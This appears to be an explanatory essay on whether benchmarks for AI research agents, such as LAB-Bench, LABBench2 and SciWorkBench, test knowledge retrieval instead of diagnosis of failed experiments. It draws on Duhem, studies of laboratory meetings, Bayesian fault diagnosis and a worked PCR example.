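# Whether benchmarks for AI research agents measure knowledge retrieval rather than reasoning about experimental failure

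## What is an AI research agent, and what does a benchmark for one measure?

An AI research agent is a language model that works on a research task over many steps, using tools such as a code interpreter, a search engine or laboratory equipment. The software that supplies the model's tools, memory and instructions is called its harness. Companies and research institutes compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring each one. In recent years, benchmark builders have moved from exam questions towards tasks that resemble a scientist's daily work. As they have done so, critics have argued that many benchmarks reward an agent for knowing or finding facts, while much of real research is working out why an experiment went wrong.

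Scientists seldom send agents tidy requests. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) drew 178 opening messages from users of K-Dense Web, a commercial research agent, and 70% of these messages had files attached. A typical user might send gene-activity counts from an experiment and ask which genes differ between two groups, and whether an apparent difference between batches of samples is real. The study's harness gave every model a command shell, tools for reading and editing files, and web search.

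*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark by Alibaba Group and several universities, includes a run on blood-cell data that shows how an agent gets from question to result. The data come from a laboratory method that tags each cell with a DNA barcode and counts which genes are active in it. Sometimes two cells share a barcode (a "doublet"), and sometimes a cell has broken down before the count. Someone therefore has to sort the barcodes into single cells, doublets, poor-quality cells and doubtful cases before drawing any biological conclusion. The agent wrote code for this, ran into missing software and bugs, and fell back on rules of thumb about cell quality and marker genes. It then confirmed that its output covered the cells, had the right format and was complete. Zhang and colleagues judged that it did too little to test whether the evidence separated doublets from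 degraded or ambiguous cells.

Papers use the word "failure" for two different things, and this run contains both. The doublets and broken cells are a small experimental failure, because something went wrong at the bench and the data are misleading if taken at face value. The shallow check is an agent failure, a mistake by the agent itself. Zhang and colleagues' "failure analysis" covers agent failures, such as not turning knowledge into a working procedure or not revisiting an early decision. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) is referring to experiments when it leaves the debugging of "real experimental failures" to future work. A benchmark paper can therefore discuss failures at length even if none of its tasks contains a failed experiment. The two kinds of failure can overlap when an agent carries out the experiment, since its own mistake may then be the fault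 it has to find.

### The parts of a benchmark item

An item is one task in a benchmark, together with its materials and its scoring rule. Zhang and colleagues describe in detail an item about ruthenium oxides, which are catalysts for making oxygen from water in acid. The agent receives written instructions and 118 files derived from a published article, including 26 worksheets of measurements, 72 curves and two atomic structures. It must choose one of five explanations for why some of these oxides last far longer than others, including the loss of ruthenium into the solution, a change in the metal's oxidation state, and a coupling of processes inside the catalyst with processes at its reacting surface. It must also return a script that generates seven files, one of which sets out the evidence for and against each explanation.

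A grader marks the open-ended answer against a rubric, a list of separate criteria worth 100 points in total. Auditing the data earns up to 20 points, recomputing numbers from it up to 30, and picking the right explanation five. Most of the rest are for comparing explanations and laying out the chain of evidence. An agent could therefore get half the points without weighing one cause against another. The task somewhat resembles a diagnosis, since rival causes compete for the same evidence, but the question is how a material degrades, not what went wrong in an experiment, and the agent cannot order a further test. The agent has no internet access, but the instructions include the article's DOI, its permanent identifier, and a model that saw the article in training might remember its conclusion. That alone would earn only five points.

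*GeneBench* (Li and Ho, 2026), a genetics benchmark from OpenAI, instead gives the agent a short prompt and simulated data with realistic flaws, and requires it to report a specific quantity. To get there, the agent must make between 3 and 13 decisions where a plausible wrong choice would change the answer. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the similarly named LAB-Bench discussed below, uses real laboratory records cut off at the moment of a decision. The agent must commit to the next step without seeing what the laboratory decided.

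The scoring method limits what kinds of questions a benchmark can include. Multiple choice is the simplest method. FutureHouse used it throughout *LAB-Bench* because it did not think models were reliable enough to grade open answers, but it conceded that a model can beat chance by eliminating unlikely options and guessing. Exact match, which compares a short answer with a stored one, is the most common method. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences up to 2024 and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the scoring. A model judged answers in 17.1% of the benchmarks, and people rated them in 13.0%.

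Code can grade tasks that have many right answers. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), the successor to LAB-Bench, tests an agent's primers (the short DNA strands that start a copying reaction) by simulating the reaction with them. Li and Ho instead check the agent's number against a target, which they can do because they simulated the data themselves and confirmed that plausible wrong analyses give clearly different numbers. These rules are all forms of endpoint scoring, which grades only the final answer or result. A rubric can also cover the steps, decisions and records that led there, which is called process grading. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) argues for process grading on the grounds that a response may reach the right broad conclusion and still overlook a key limitation of the assay.

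Rubrics bring their own trouble, because somebody has to apply them. Sivakumar and colleagues, who built their benchmark at the laboratory-software company Benchling, give each criterion *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and have a language model award a mark *s<sub>i</sub>* of 0, 1 or 2. The score of an answer is

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / (2 Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*),

a number between 0 and 1. When a second model re-marked 20 of the tasks, the average score rose by 0.057. The main text of the paper reports no significant difference between the two graders, yet the 95% interval around that shift, 0.038 to 0.078, excludes zero. Small gaps between agents on a rubric may thus owe something to the choice of judge.

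Zhang and colleagues rate exact match as highly suitable for information retrieval and poorly suited to scientific workflows. If they are right, benchmark builders would be drawn towards retrieval just because it is easier to mark automatically, even if nobody had decided that it matters more.

### Retrieval, diagnosis and construct validity

Ashu Singhal, Benchling's president, writes in *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?* that a textbook can explain how the gene-editing method CRISPR works, but it cannot teach anyone to troubleshoot a CRISPR protocol when the cells die after transfection, the step that brings the editing machinery into them. In this example, a model that explains what the cutting enzyme does from what it learned in training is using recall. A model that searches for a published protocol and reports the recommended dose of reagent is using lookup, which means finding an answer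 that a document or database states. Retrieval includes both recall and lookup. Reading the share of surviving cells off a given chart is extraction.

To diagnose an experimental failure is to work out its cause by weighing possible causes against evidence and choosing tests that separate them. When cells die after gene editing, for example, the reagent may be toxic, the cells may already have been in poor health, or the edit may have destroyed a gene they need. A control dish that gets the reagent without the editing machinery would help narrow this down. If those cells die too, the more likely cause is the reagent or the handling, and if they live, it is what the reagent carried. Sivakumar and colleagues similarly define a troubleshooting task as one that presents a failed, degraded or anomalous outcome and requires probable causes together with a fix or a discriminating test. Diagnosis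 draws on recall at every step, since nobody can suspect a toxic reagent without knowing that reagents can be toxic, but there is a dispute over whether recall is enough.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. Bean and colleagues divide it into four parts: the phenomenon of interest, the task that stands in for it, the metric that scores the task, and the claim based on the result. In a well-known set of school mathematics problems, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a word problem and the metric is exact match. Validity can fail at any step from phenomenon to claim. Only 53.4% of the benchmarks they reviewed came with any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than a tenth used complete real-world tasks. Their sample ends in 2024, so it misses most of the benchmarks at issue here.

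Statistical evidence also suggests that a benchmark's "knowledge" or "reasoning" label is a poor guide to what it measures. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank 53 models. If reasoning tests measured something distinct, their rankings should agree more closely with one another than with those of knowledge tests. For capability benchmarks, they often did not. This doesn't show that reasoning tests measure only knowledge, because a model that is better in general will tend to rank higher on both. Only 17 of the 56 benchmarks concerned capabilities, and all of them were single-turn tasks, without the long chains of tool use typical of research agents.

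### The critics and what they claim

OpenAI's benchmark teams have repeatedly made this criticism in 2026. Li and Ho write that earlier biology tests "mostly measure knowledge retrieval", routine pipeline runs or one isolated step of an analysis. Liu, Ho and colleagues, in *LifeSciBench*, call the questions in most biological benchmarks "narrowly scoped and purely knowledge-based". OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) says that research depends on judgement about what the data can support, as well as on recalling facts and following a set workflow. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, comes closest to addressing experimental failure. It says that everyday laboratory work involves failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations, and that tests based on charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss that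 ambiguity.

Zhang and colleagues' main objection is instead that existing benchmarks give the agent cleaned inputs and a predefined procedure, so it doesn't need to decide whether the data are reliable. Like Li and Ho, they are criticizing more than retrieval, since a routine computation on clean data can be hard and require no lookup, yet still leave nothing to diagnose. Singhal makes the point most bluntly: "knowing biology and doing biology are different things".

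Nearly all of these critics were presenting a new benchmark, which they justified by the gap they alleged in existing ones. That does not make them wrong, but their descriptions of rival benchmarks deserve some caution. Zhang and colleagues compare seven benchmarks on five properties and credit only their own with all five in full. Some papers also make milder claims in the body than in their headline statements. Sivakumar and colleagues, including Singhal, acknowledge that recent benchmarks have expanded beyond simple fact recall, and Liu and colleagues make a similar concession a page after their abstract.

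FutureHouse, a research organisation that aims to automate science, had made the same complaint about earlier benchmarks. "Most evals for science today measure knowledge," it wrote in July 2024, and it offered LAB-Bench as a test of the tasks that research requires, including extracting information from papers, retrieving it from databases, and reasoning about figures and laboratory protocols. FutureHouse thus counted lookup as research, which it often is. The 2026 critics group lookup with knowledge instead, so part of the disagreement is over what counts as knowledge. Laurent and colleagues, who built LAB-Bench, have since conceded that they chose its multiple-choice format to make marking easier and that supplying a figure without the surrounding paper is somewhat unrealistic.

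Once the vocabulary is settled, the criticism comes down to three claims that need different evidence.

- **Agents can answer the items by retrieval.** Experiments can test this, for example by taking away an item's data or the agent's search tool and seeing whether the score holds up, or by using results that no model could have met in training.
- **The items contain no failure to diagnose.** Here someone has to read the items and see whether any experiment in them went wrong, and whether the agent has to find out why.
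- **Scores do not track skill at diagnosis.** Checking this takes a separate measure of diagnosis, such as performance on experiments with planted faults (errors that somebody put in on purpose, so that the cause is known), and a comparison of how the two measures rank the same agents.

Whether a benchmark includes experimental failures is a separate question from whether its scores reflect the ability to reason about them. A model may identify a fault planted in a protocol because every manual warns against that mistake. A set of exam questions with no failed experiments could also rank agents just as a test of diagnosis would, if general ability drives performance on both, and Desai and colleagues' correlations make that possibility hard to dismiss.

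## What does it take to diagnose a failed experiment?

To diagnose a failed experiment, a scientist first has to notice that a result is wrong and list what could have caused it. The scientist then weighs those causes, chooses tests that can tell them apart, and updates how likely each cause seems after each test. Several rounds may pass before one cause stands out. The scientist then repairs the experiment and checks that it now works. In practice, people combine these steps, or go back to an earlier one when a test rules out every cause on the list.

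The psychologists Baker and Dunbar (1996) recorded several of these steps at a single meeting of a Canadian immunology laboratory. Their paper, *Constraints on the experimental design process in real-world science*, follows a graduate student they call Ellen, who could not get in situ hybridisation to work. In this technique, a researcher places a DNA probe on a slice of tissue and looks where it sticks. Ellen planned several changes that might help the probe reach its target or reduce the background signal, including switching from chemically fixed tissue to freshly frozen tissue. The head of the laboratory asked about a positive control, here a type of cell to which the probe ought to stick. Ellen wanted to concentrate on her tissues first, but the head insisted on the control. Baker and Dunbar point out that without such cells, a blank slide could mean either that her hypothesis was wrong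 or that the technique had failed.

Each attempt took about six weeks, so Ellen arranged to try several changes in parallel instead of one at a time. That saves time, but it can fix the problem without revealing its cause. If she changed both the tissue and the chemical treatment on the same slide and the probe then stuck, she would have a working method but couldn't tell which change had mattered.

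### What a failed prediction leaves open

A hypothesis predicts the result of an experiment only in combination with assumptions about the instruments, the materials and the procedure. If the predicted result does not appear, it follows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The French physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem described this problem in the early twentieth century in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He compared a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine the wheels one by one, with a doctor, who has to infer the source of an illness from symptoms that affect the whole body. Duhem thought that a physicist with a failing theory was in the doctor's position.

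The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* describes two nearly identical cases of this problem in astronomy. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, they tried the same approach and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained Mercury's orbit. The failed predictions alone gave astronomers no way to distinguish the two cases.

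Duhem confined his argument mainly to physics. He believed that a physiologist could compare a theory with the facts more directly, although he granted that the physiologist's thermometer also depends on physical theory. Later philosophers have mostly extended his argument to every science. To test a claim about what a gene does, for example, a biologist has to assume a lot about how to identify the gene and what other genes are doing.

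In practice, laboratories use controls to diagnose failed experiments. *Conceptualizing experimental controls using the potential outcomes framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2021) describes positive and negative controls as measurements designed to detect systematic sources of unwanted variation. *Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery* (Baker and Dunbar, 2000) sorts controls by purpose. A "baseline" control is identical to the experiment except that it lacks one key feature, such as a reagent. A "known standard" control applies the technique to material for which the right result is already known. In transcripts of laboratory meetings, biologists used baseline controls when they were testing a hypothesis and known standards when they were worried about error. Science students asked to design experiments with the same two goals made the same choices.

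In Duhem's terms, testing a known standard removes *H* from the possible causes of failure. If the probe fails to stick even to cells that should bind it, the fault must lie in the procedure or the control itself, not in Ellen's theory about the disease. A success rules out faults only in the assumptions that the control shares with the experiment. Her control cells could light up even if bad preparation had ruined her tissue. Still, a biologist who can swap one ingredient at a time is closer to the watchmaker than Duhem's physicist was.

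### What biologists did with unexpected results

Kevin Dunbar spent a year in four molecular biology laboratories at a major American university and recorded their weekly meetings. *How scientists think* reports on four meetings of one laboratory, which covered 70 experimental conditions. The results matched the researchers' predictions in 22 conditions and were unexpected in 18. The other 30 were exploratory, meaning that nobody had made a prediction. The group had 176 exchanges about the unexpected results, compared with 23 about the expected ones.

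*Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein, Dunbar and colleagues, 2004) reports a larger count, from 12 meetings in three laboratories. Of 417 results, 223 (53%) contradicted the researchers' predictions. At first, the researchers blamed the method for 196 of these, for instance a wrong incubation temperature, and offered theoretical explanations for only 27 (12%). They followed up 154 of the surprises by repeating the experiment, changing the method or looking at similar control conditions in other experiments, and the unexpected result recurred in 84 cases. They then explained 51 of those 84 (61%) by theory and 33 by method.

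In interviews after the meetings, the researchers suggested that they suspected the method first because they knew how often methods go wrong. Baker and Dunbar likewise say it is common knowledge among biologists that at least as many experiments "don't work" as "do work". The biologists rarely attributed a failure to chance. They assumed that something had gone wrong during the run and that the right controls could reveal what it was.

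These counts describe what scientists proposed. Fugelsang and colleagues did not establish whether the proposals were correct, so the counts don't show how often experts diagnose failures successfully, which would be useful to compare with an agent's score. The study also covered only leading laboratories in a single field in the 1990s. Still, the pattern makes sense, because a surprising result that recurs is unlikely to come from a one-off slip. It could still come from a fault in the method, such as a wrong temperature in the protocol, which would spoil every run.

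The same records suggest that two kinds of failure are easy to miss. In an exploratory experiment, there is no prediction for a bad result to contradict. And when a result matched the prediction, the researchers usually went on to the next experiment in their plan, so a contaminated sample that happens to give the hoped-for answer may never be checked. Noticing failure depends partly on a habit of doubting good results, and a benchmark item that begins by saying the experiment failed doesn't test for that habit.

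People can also hold on to an expectation for too long. In a companion experiment, Fugelsang and colleagues asked 32 students to judge whether a red pill made patients happy, after telling them either that a plausible mechanism existed, that none did, or something neutral. Patient data changed the students' ratings most when the mechanism was plausible. This difference was statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 patients but had faded by 40. It is reasonable to discount surprising data to some extent, and Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how much.

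### Weighing causes and choosing the next test

Let *P*(*c*) be the probability of a cause *c* before a test, and let *P*(*r* | *c*) be the probability of getting result *r* if *c* is the true cause. After the result comes in, the probability of the cause is

*P*(*c* | *r*) = *P*(*r* | *c*) × *P*(*c*) / *P*(*r*),

where *P*(*r*) is the sum of *P*(*r* | *c*) × *P*(*c*) over all the causes on the list. A cause gains ground if it made the result more likely than the other causes did, on average. If every cause predicts the same result, the odds stay where they were.

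The rule applies once a result is in, but the diagnostician also has to decide which test to run. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, worked this out for a computer program that troubleshoots digital circuits. They measure uncertainty by entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p<sub>i</sub>* log<sub>2</sub> *p<sub>i</sub>*,

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the current probability of cause *i*. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and two equally likely causes amount to one bit of uncertainty. Entropy falls to zero when one cause is certain. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy now minus the average entropy afterwards, with each possible result weighted by its probability:

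gain = *H* − Σ *P*(*r*) *H<sub>r</sub>*.

When tests are free of noise and every cause predicts a definite result, a test's expected information gain equals the entropy of its results, −Σ *P*(*r*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*r*), so a diagnostician only needs to know how likely each result is to calculate it. The best yes-or-no test is therefore the one whose result is hardest to guess in advance.

One of their examples is a chain of four components in which the input is right but the final output is wrong. The best place to measure is the middle, because either result rules out half the chain. A biologist with a long protocol can do the same by checking the product halfway through. If the first component is more likely to fail than the rest, it can be better to measure right after it.

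Another example shows why a repair needs confirming. Three multipliers feed two adders, and both adders should output 12, but the first outputs 10. At least one part must be faulty among the first adder and the two multipliers that feed it. One of those multipliers also feeds the second adder, which correctly outputs 12, so if that multiplier were faulty, a second fault would have to cancel its error. The most likely faulty parts are therefore the first adder and the multiplier that only it uses, each with a probability of 0.478 if every part began with a 1% chance of failing. The signal between those two parts turns out to be correct when measured, which raises the probability of a fault in the first adder alone to 0.942.

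In this example, however, the first adder was fine. The shared multiplier was putting out 4 instead of 6, and a fault in the second adder happened to cancel the error. Two more measurements raised the probability of this pair of faults to 97.0%. An engineer who had stopped at 94% and replaced the first adder would still have seen the wrong output of 10.

Faults are easier to diagnose in circuits than in laboratory experiments in several respects. The program has a complete model of the device and a known failure rate for each part, and it assumes that all measurements take equal effort. It looks only one test ahead, because working out the best whole sequence takes too much computation. A biologist may have to choose between a test that takes an afternoon and one that takes six weeks, and usually has only a rough idea at best of how often each step fails. De Kleer and Williams also note that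 someone troubleshooting a device assumes the design is right and looks for the broken part, while someone forming a theory assumes the world is right and looks for the error in the theory. Scientists with a strange result often don't know which of these tasks they face, as the shift from 12% to 61% suggests.

### A PCR that yields nothing

The polymerase chain reaction (PCR) copies a chosen stretch of DNA until there is enough to detect. It needs a template (the DNA sample that contains the stretch), two primers that match the ends of the stretch, a suitable temperature programme, and reagents that include a copying enzyme. Suppose a student runs a PCR and gets no product. From past experience, the laboratory estimates the probability of a bad template at 0.5, wrong primers or a wrong temperature at 0.3, and a dead reagent at 0.2 (illustrative figures). Assume that exactly one of these is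 the cause and that the tests are free of noise. The initial uncertainty about the cause is 1.49 bits.

The student has a second template and a second pair of primers that have worked before, and can combine either with their own materials. The known-good primers come with the temperature that suits them. Every test uses the same suspect reagents.

| Test | Causes under which it gives a product | Chance of a product | Expected gain (bits) | Chance of then naming the right cause |
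|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the same reaction | None | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Known-good template, known-good primers | Bad template; wrong primers or temperature | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| Own template, known-good primers | Wrong primers or temperature | 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.8 |
| Known-good template, own primers | Bad template | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.8 |

Repeating the reaction would not help distinguish between the three causes, since all of them would spoil it again. A repeat would be a good test if one-off slips were also a possible cause. If such slips caused half of all failures, a repeat would yield a full bit of information, and it takes very little thought. This may be why researchers so often begin with one.

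The best first test is to run the known-good template with the student's own primers. If this gives a product, the student's template was bad. If it fails, the template is not the cause, and by Bayes' rule the probability is now 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 for the primers or temperature and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for the reagent. A reaction with known-good template and known-good primers then distinguishes between these two. This approach takes 1.5 tests on average, compared with 1.7 when starting with the student's own template and known-good primers, and 1.8 when starting with everything known-good.

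Those differences are small, and a sensible student might ignore them and set up two control reactions on the same day, one with the known-good template and the student's own primers, and one with everything known-good. Together, the two results are enough to identify any of the three causes. Running tests in parallel is more useful when each result takes weeks, as it did for Ellen.

The assumption of a single cause can fail too. If both the template and the primers are bad, replacing only one changes nothing, but replacing both makes the reaction work. No single cause on the list would produce these results, so a careful diagnostician would conclude that the list was too short. Someone who stopped after replacing the template would see no product and might wrongly rule out the template.

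A troubleshooting question might say only that a PCR gave no product and ask for the most likely cause. Someone who always blames the template will be right half the time, without any evidence from the experiment. A language model trained on many PCR guides could give the same answer from memory. The question can therefore be a fair test of whether a model can recall what usually goes wrong, but a correct answer is poor evidence that it can diagnose a particular failure.

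The question becomes harder to answer from recall if it adds that the student's primers also failed on a known-good template. That result rules out the most common cause, so an answer based on frequency alone will be wrong. Recall could still help, because a manual may well advise suspecting the primers or the reagents when that control fails. A less familiar combination of results would leave the model with more to work out. The last two tests in the table leave the student equally likely to name the right cause, although one yields more information. A scoring rule would have to consider the choice of test, not just the final answer, to distinguish them.

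### Where diagnosis needs knowledge

Diagnosis still depends on knowledge. Researchers need it to list the possible causes, as with the toxic reagent in gene editing, and to estimate the numbers that go into Bayes' rule. The starting probabilities come from experience of how often each thing goes wrong, and the predicted results come from an understanding of how the reaction works. Choosing a test also requires knowing which materials in the freezer are reliable.

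Some of this knowledge can be looked up. When Ellen proposed using frozen tissue, the head of her lab asked how many groups had published results from fixed tissue, and argued that a method that worked elsewhere should work for them. It is useful for an agent to search the literature at such a point, and a benchmark that forbade all retrieval would test a rather artificial kind of diagnosis.

Some of the knowledge used to diagnose a failed experiment is specific to one laboratory. Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 laboratory meetings, and scientists used 10 of them to fix an experiment that had gone wrong. Typically they proposed to replace one step of the faulty procedure with the corresponding step from a similar experiment. Across all purposes, 31 analogies drew on a specific case from the organism the researchers were working on, and 22 of those came from experiments in their own laboratory.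 Much of what a troubleshooter remembers may therefore never have appeared in a textbook or paper, and a model would have to get it from the laboratory's own records.

Knowledge may be nearly all that is needed to diagnose routine failures. If one of two causes accounts for 95% of cases, only 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain. A technician who simply replaces whatever is usually at fault is then acting sensibly, as long as somebody checks that the replacement worked. Memory is less useful when the method is new to the laboratory, as Ellen's was, or when the first fix has not worked. The usual causes are then less likely, and what to try next depends more on the results already in hand.

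## What do question-and-answer and figure-reading benchmarks ask for?

A question-and-answer benchmark gives a model questions, and a grader compares each reply with a stored answer. The tasks range from solving postgraduate exam problems to reading a single value from a chart. The shortest way to answer a question helps show how much diagnosis it requires, because a model can earn the mark that way even if the question's author meant to test a different skill.

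### Exam questions

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of 448 multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. A question in its style might give the lifetimes of two excited states of an atom and ask which of four energy gaps would be wide enough to tell the states apart. A physicist can answer this with one remembered formula and one division. A state with lifetime τ has an energy blurred by about ħ/τ, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a lifetime of a billionth of a second, the blur is a little under a millionth of an electronvolt, so the right option is the one gap that is much wider.

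The "Google-proof" label rests on a test with people, which *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises. Skilled non-experts with unrestricted web access spent more than 30 minutes on a question on average and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. Experts who held or were working towards a doctorate in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later identified as flawed. This is good evidence that searching the web is little help to people without the background. It is weaker evidence against recall, because a language model, unlike the non-experts, has already been trained on much of the specialist literature.

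Researchers mostly report GPQA scores on Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that two experts both answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. This filter favours questions that require something experts have and clever non-experts lack. Part of that is a trained way of thinking, but a lot of it is probably specialised knowledge, because non-experts could have solved a puzzle that needed only careful thought. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* nevertheless describes Diamond's problems as demanding deep, multi-step reasoning, while Laurent and colleagues place GPQA among static tests that capture "rote knowledge". As the atomic example suggests, a question can need both knowledge and reasoning. Either way, the model does not have to check whether the facts in the question are sound.

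Humanity's Last Exam, published in 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has about 2,500 questions from many academic fields. It includes only questions that leading models of the time got wrong. One published sample question is how many pairs of tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The quickest way to answer it is to know or find one anatomical description. Other questions require long derivations, so the overall score reflects both knowledge of obscure facts and hard reasoning.

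Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports 54.9% on HLE-Verified, a checked version of the exam, and presents the score as a sign of multi-step reasoning. The announcement does not specify alongside the score whether the model could search the web. A question like the one about the hummingbird tests recall if the model cannot search, but lookup if it can.

### The eight categories of LAB-Bench

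LAB-Bench, which FutureHouse released in 2024, has 2,457 multiple-choice questions in eight categories.

| Category | What a question asks for | Shortest route |
|---|---|---|
| LitQA2 | A finding in one particular paper | Find the paper and read it |
| SuppQA | A detail in a paper's supplementary files | Find the files and open the right one |
| DbQA | An entry in a biological database | Query the database |
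| FigQA | A value or comparison in a given figure | Read the figure |
| TableQA | A value or comparison in a given table | Read the table |
| SeqQA | A property of a DNA or protein sequence, or a change to it | Run sequence software |
| ProtocolQA | The correction to a faulty laboratory protocol | Spot the step that departs from normal practice |
| Cloning Scenarios | A detail of a plan for cutting and joining DNA | Work through the plan, preferably with software |

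In the first five categories, the task ends once the agent has found or read off information already in a document, database or image. FutureHouse points out, though, that FigQA questions often require a model to identify several elements of a figure. Suppose a chart shows how many cells survive at a low and a high dose of two drugs, and the question is which drug has the larger drop in cell survival between doses. The reader has to match colours to drugs, read four bars, subtract twice and compare. These steps involve inference, but none requires questioning the data in the chart. A scientist at the bench might also wonder whether the cells were healthy before anyone added a drug, but would get no credit for that here.

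Every model that FutureHouse tested in 2024 did far worse than people on these tasks, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly beat people on table questions in precision, the share of correct answers among the questions it chose to attempt. But the comparison was uneven, because people could use any tool except an AI chatbot and the models had no tools. A model that cannot open a database has to answer a database question from memory or guess, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

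Models can handle figures, tables and protocols without tools, so the lack of tools does not explain their results on these tasks. On figures, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored close to chance. This is a weakness in a research assistant, so it made sense to measure figure reading in 2024.

FutureHouse thought that human-level scores on the benchmark as a whole were necessary but not sufficient for a useful scientific collaborator, and that high accuracy on its 41 Cloning Scenarios would probably be sufficient. Each of these scenarios would take a trained molecular biologist at least ten minutes. Laurent and colleagues report that models have since passed the human score on them, but that score was easy to beat because many of the human testers skipped these questions as too laborious.

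### What LABBench2 changed

In February 2026, Laurent and colleagues, by then at the company Edison Scientific, replaced the multiple-choice format with open answers and added questions on patents, clinical trials and the quality of sources. They report 1,912 tasks. They also made recall harder. For the database questions, they identified 43 data sources, partly by having a language model analyse where the data in 1,000 recent biology preprints came from or was deposited, and then asked about more obscure entries. People who had or were studying for doctorates wrote the literature questions and had to make sure that only the intended source gave the answer. A figure question had to be unanswerable from the text of the same paper.

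The most informative change is that each figure or table question comes in three versions, which differ in how much the agent has to find for itself. In the first, the agent receives the image. In the second, it receives the whole paper and has to find the right figure or table. In the third, it receives only the question and has to find the paper as well. On the leaderboard that Laurent and colleagues maintain, GPT-5.2 has the best score on all three versions of the figure questions, with 66.3%, 64.4% and 42.6%. With 101 questions per version, the two-point drop from the first version to the second means little. The 22-point drop from the second to the third is hard to put down to chance, and it shows how much of the difficulty lies in finding the paper.

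On the task families that both benchmarks cover, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2 than on LAB-Bench. Laurent and colleagues attribute the drop to open-ended answers and to more realistic conditions, such as having to search for material or open files. Neither change necessarily requires more reasoning. For example, a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest from four options will score 62.5% on average. Without the options, it will score 50% with the same knowledge and reasoning.

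### How much of LABBench2 is lookup?

The table below sorts the task types by what an agent mainly needs to answer them. The sorting is a judgement based on the builders' descriptions of the tasks. Each score is the best on the leaderboard for that task type, among models released up to early 2026.

| Main need | Task types | Tasks | Share | Best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup | Papers, patents, clinical trials | 409 | 21.4% | 85–93% |
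| Lookup | Databases, supplementary files | 211 | 11.0% | 37–45% |
| Lookup, then extraction | Figures and tables with no source supplied | 201 | 10.5% | 43% and 70% |
| Extraction | Figures and tables with the image or paper supplied | 402 | 21.0% | 64–95% |
| Several-step inference | DNA and protein sequences, cloning | 414 | 21.7% | 36–44% |
| Several-step inference or lookup | Source quality | 150 | 7.8% | 90% |
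| Diagnosis, at least in form | Faulty protocols | 125 | 6.5% | 62% |

No task type is designed to rely on recall, although an agent may still remember some of the answers. Of the tasks, 64% consist of lookup, extraction or both. This share counts each figure and table question three times, once for each version. Counting each question once leaves 1,510 questions and lowers the share to 54%.

Some of the other rows could belong in a different category. The 400 sequence tasks include designing primers that work in a simulated reaction, but also calculating what proportion of a DNA sequence consists of the letters G and C. The second task takes one line of code, so "several-step inference" overstates what it requires.

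The source-quality tasks are harder to classify. In each, the agent gets a study and a research question, and must explain why a panel of experts decided that the study did not provide appropriate evidence. A specialist could work this out from the study's design, which would take critical reasoning close to diagnosis. But the panel's explanation appears in a systematic review that anyone can read online, so an agent with a search engine may be able to look it up. If most agents did so, lookup and extraction would rise to 72% of all tasks.

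Only the protocol tasks start from a procedure that went wrong. An expert plants an error in a protocol, such as a changed incubation temperature, and the question describes the bad result. These tasks have little influence on the overall score. The leaderboard averages 15 task types with equal weight, so 14 cloning tasks count as much as 400 sequence tasks. An agent that went from finding none of the protocol errors to finding all of them would raise its overall score by about seven points. Of the 15 task types, 11 are lookup or extraction.

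Tools appear to matter more than that. GPT-5.2 averages 34.5% in its basic configuration and 60.9% with a "high" setting and tools, chiefly web search and code execution. The tools may not account for the whole gain, because the setting changed too and the second average leaves out one task type. Still, Laurent and colleagues found that tools helped most clearly on questions about papers, patents and trials, as one would expect if search supplied many of the answers.

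A task can also be hard without being a reasoning task. The best score on supplementary files is 36.8%, well below the 61.6% on faulty protocols. Laurent and colleagues suspect that the low score is largely due to the variety of file types, since the answer may be in a spreadsheet, a PDF or a figure. An agent that cannot open the right spreadsheet will fail the question even if it reasons well.

Google has since included LABBench2 in its launch table for Gemini 3.8 Flash. According to a row-by-row review of the table by the website Tabbit, the model outscores its rivals on the benchmark, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is difficult to interpret without the test conditions. One version of the test software, from Generality Labs, can run a model without tools, with tools on the provider's servers, or as an agent in an isolated computing environment, and access to a search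 engine changes what many of the questions measure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) also gives a knowledge cutoff of March 2026 for at least some subjects, a month after the questions appeared online, so the model's training data may include some of them.

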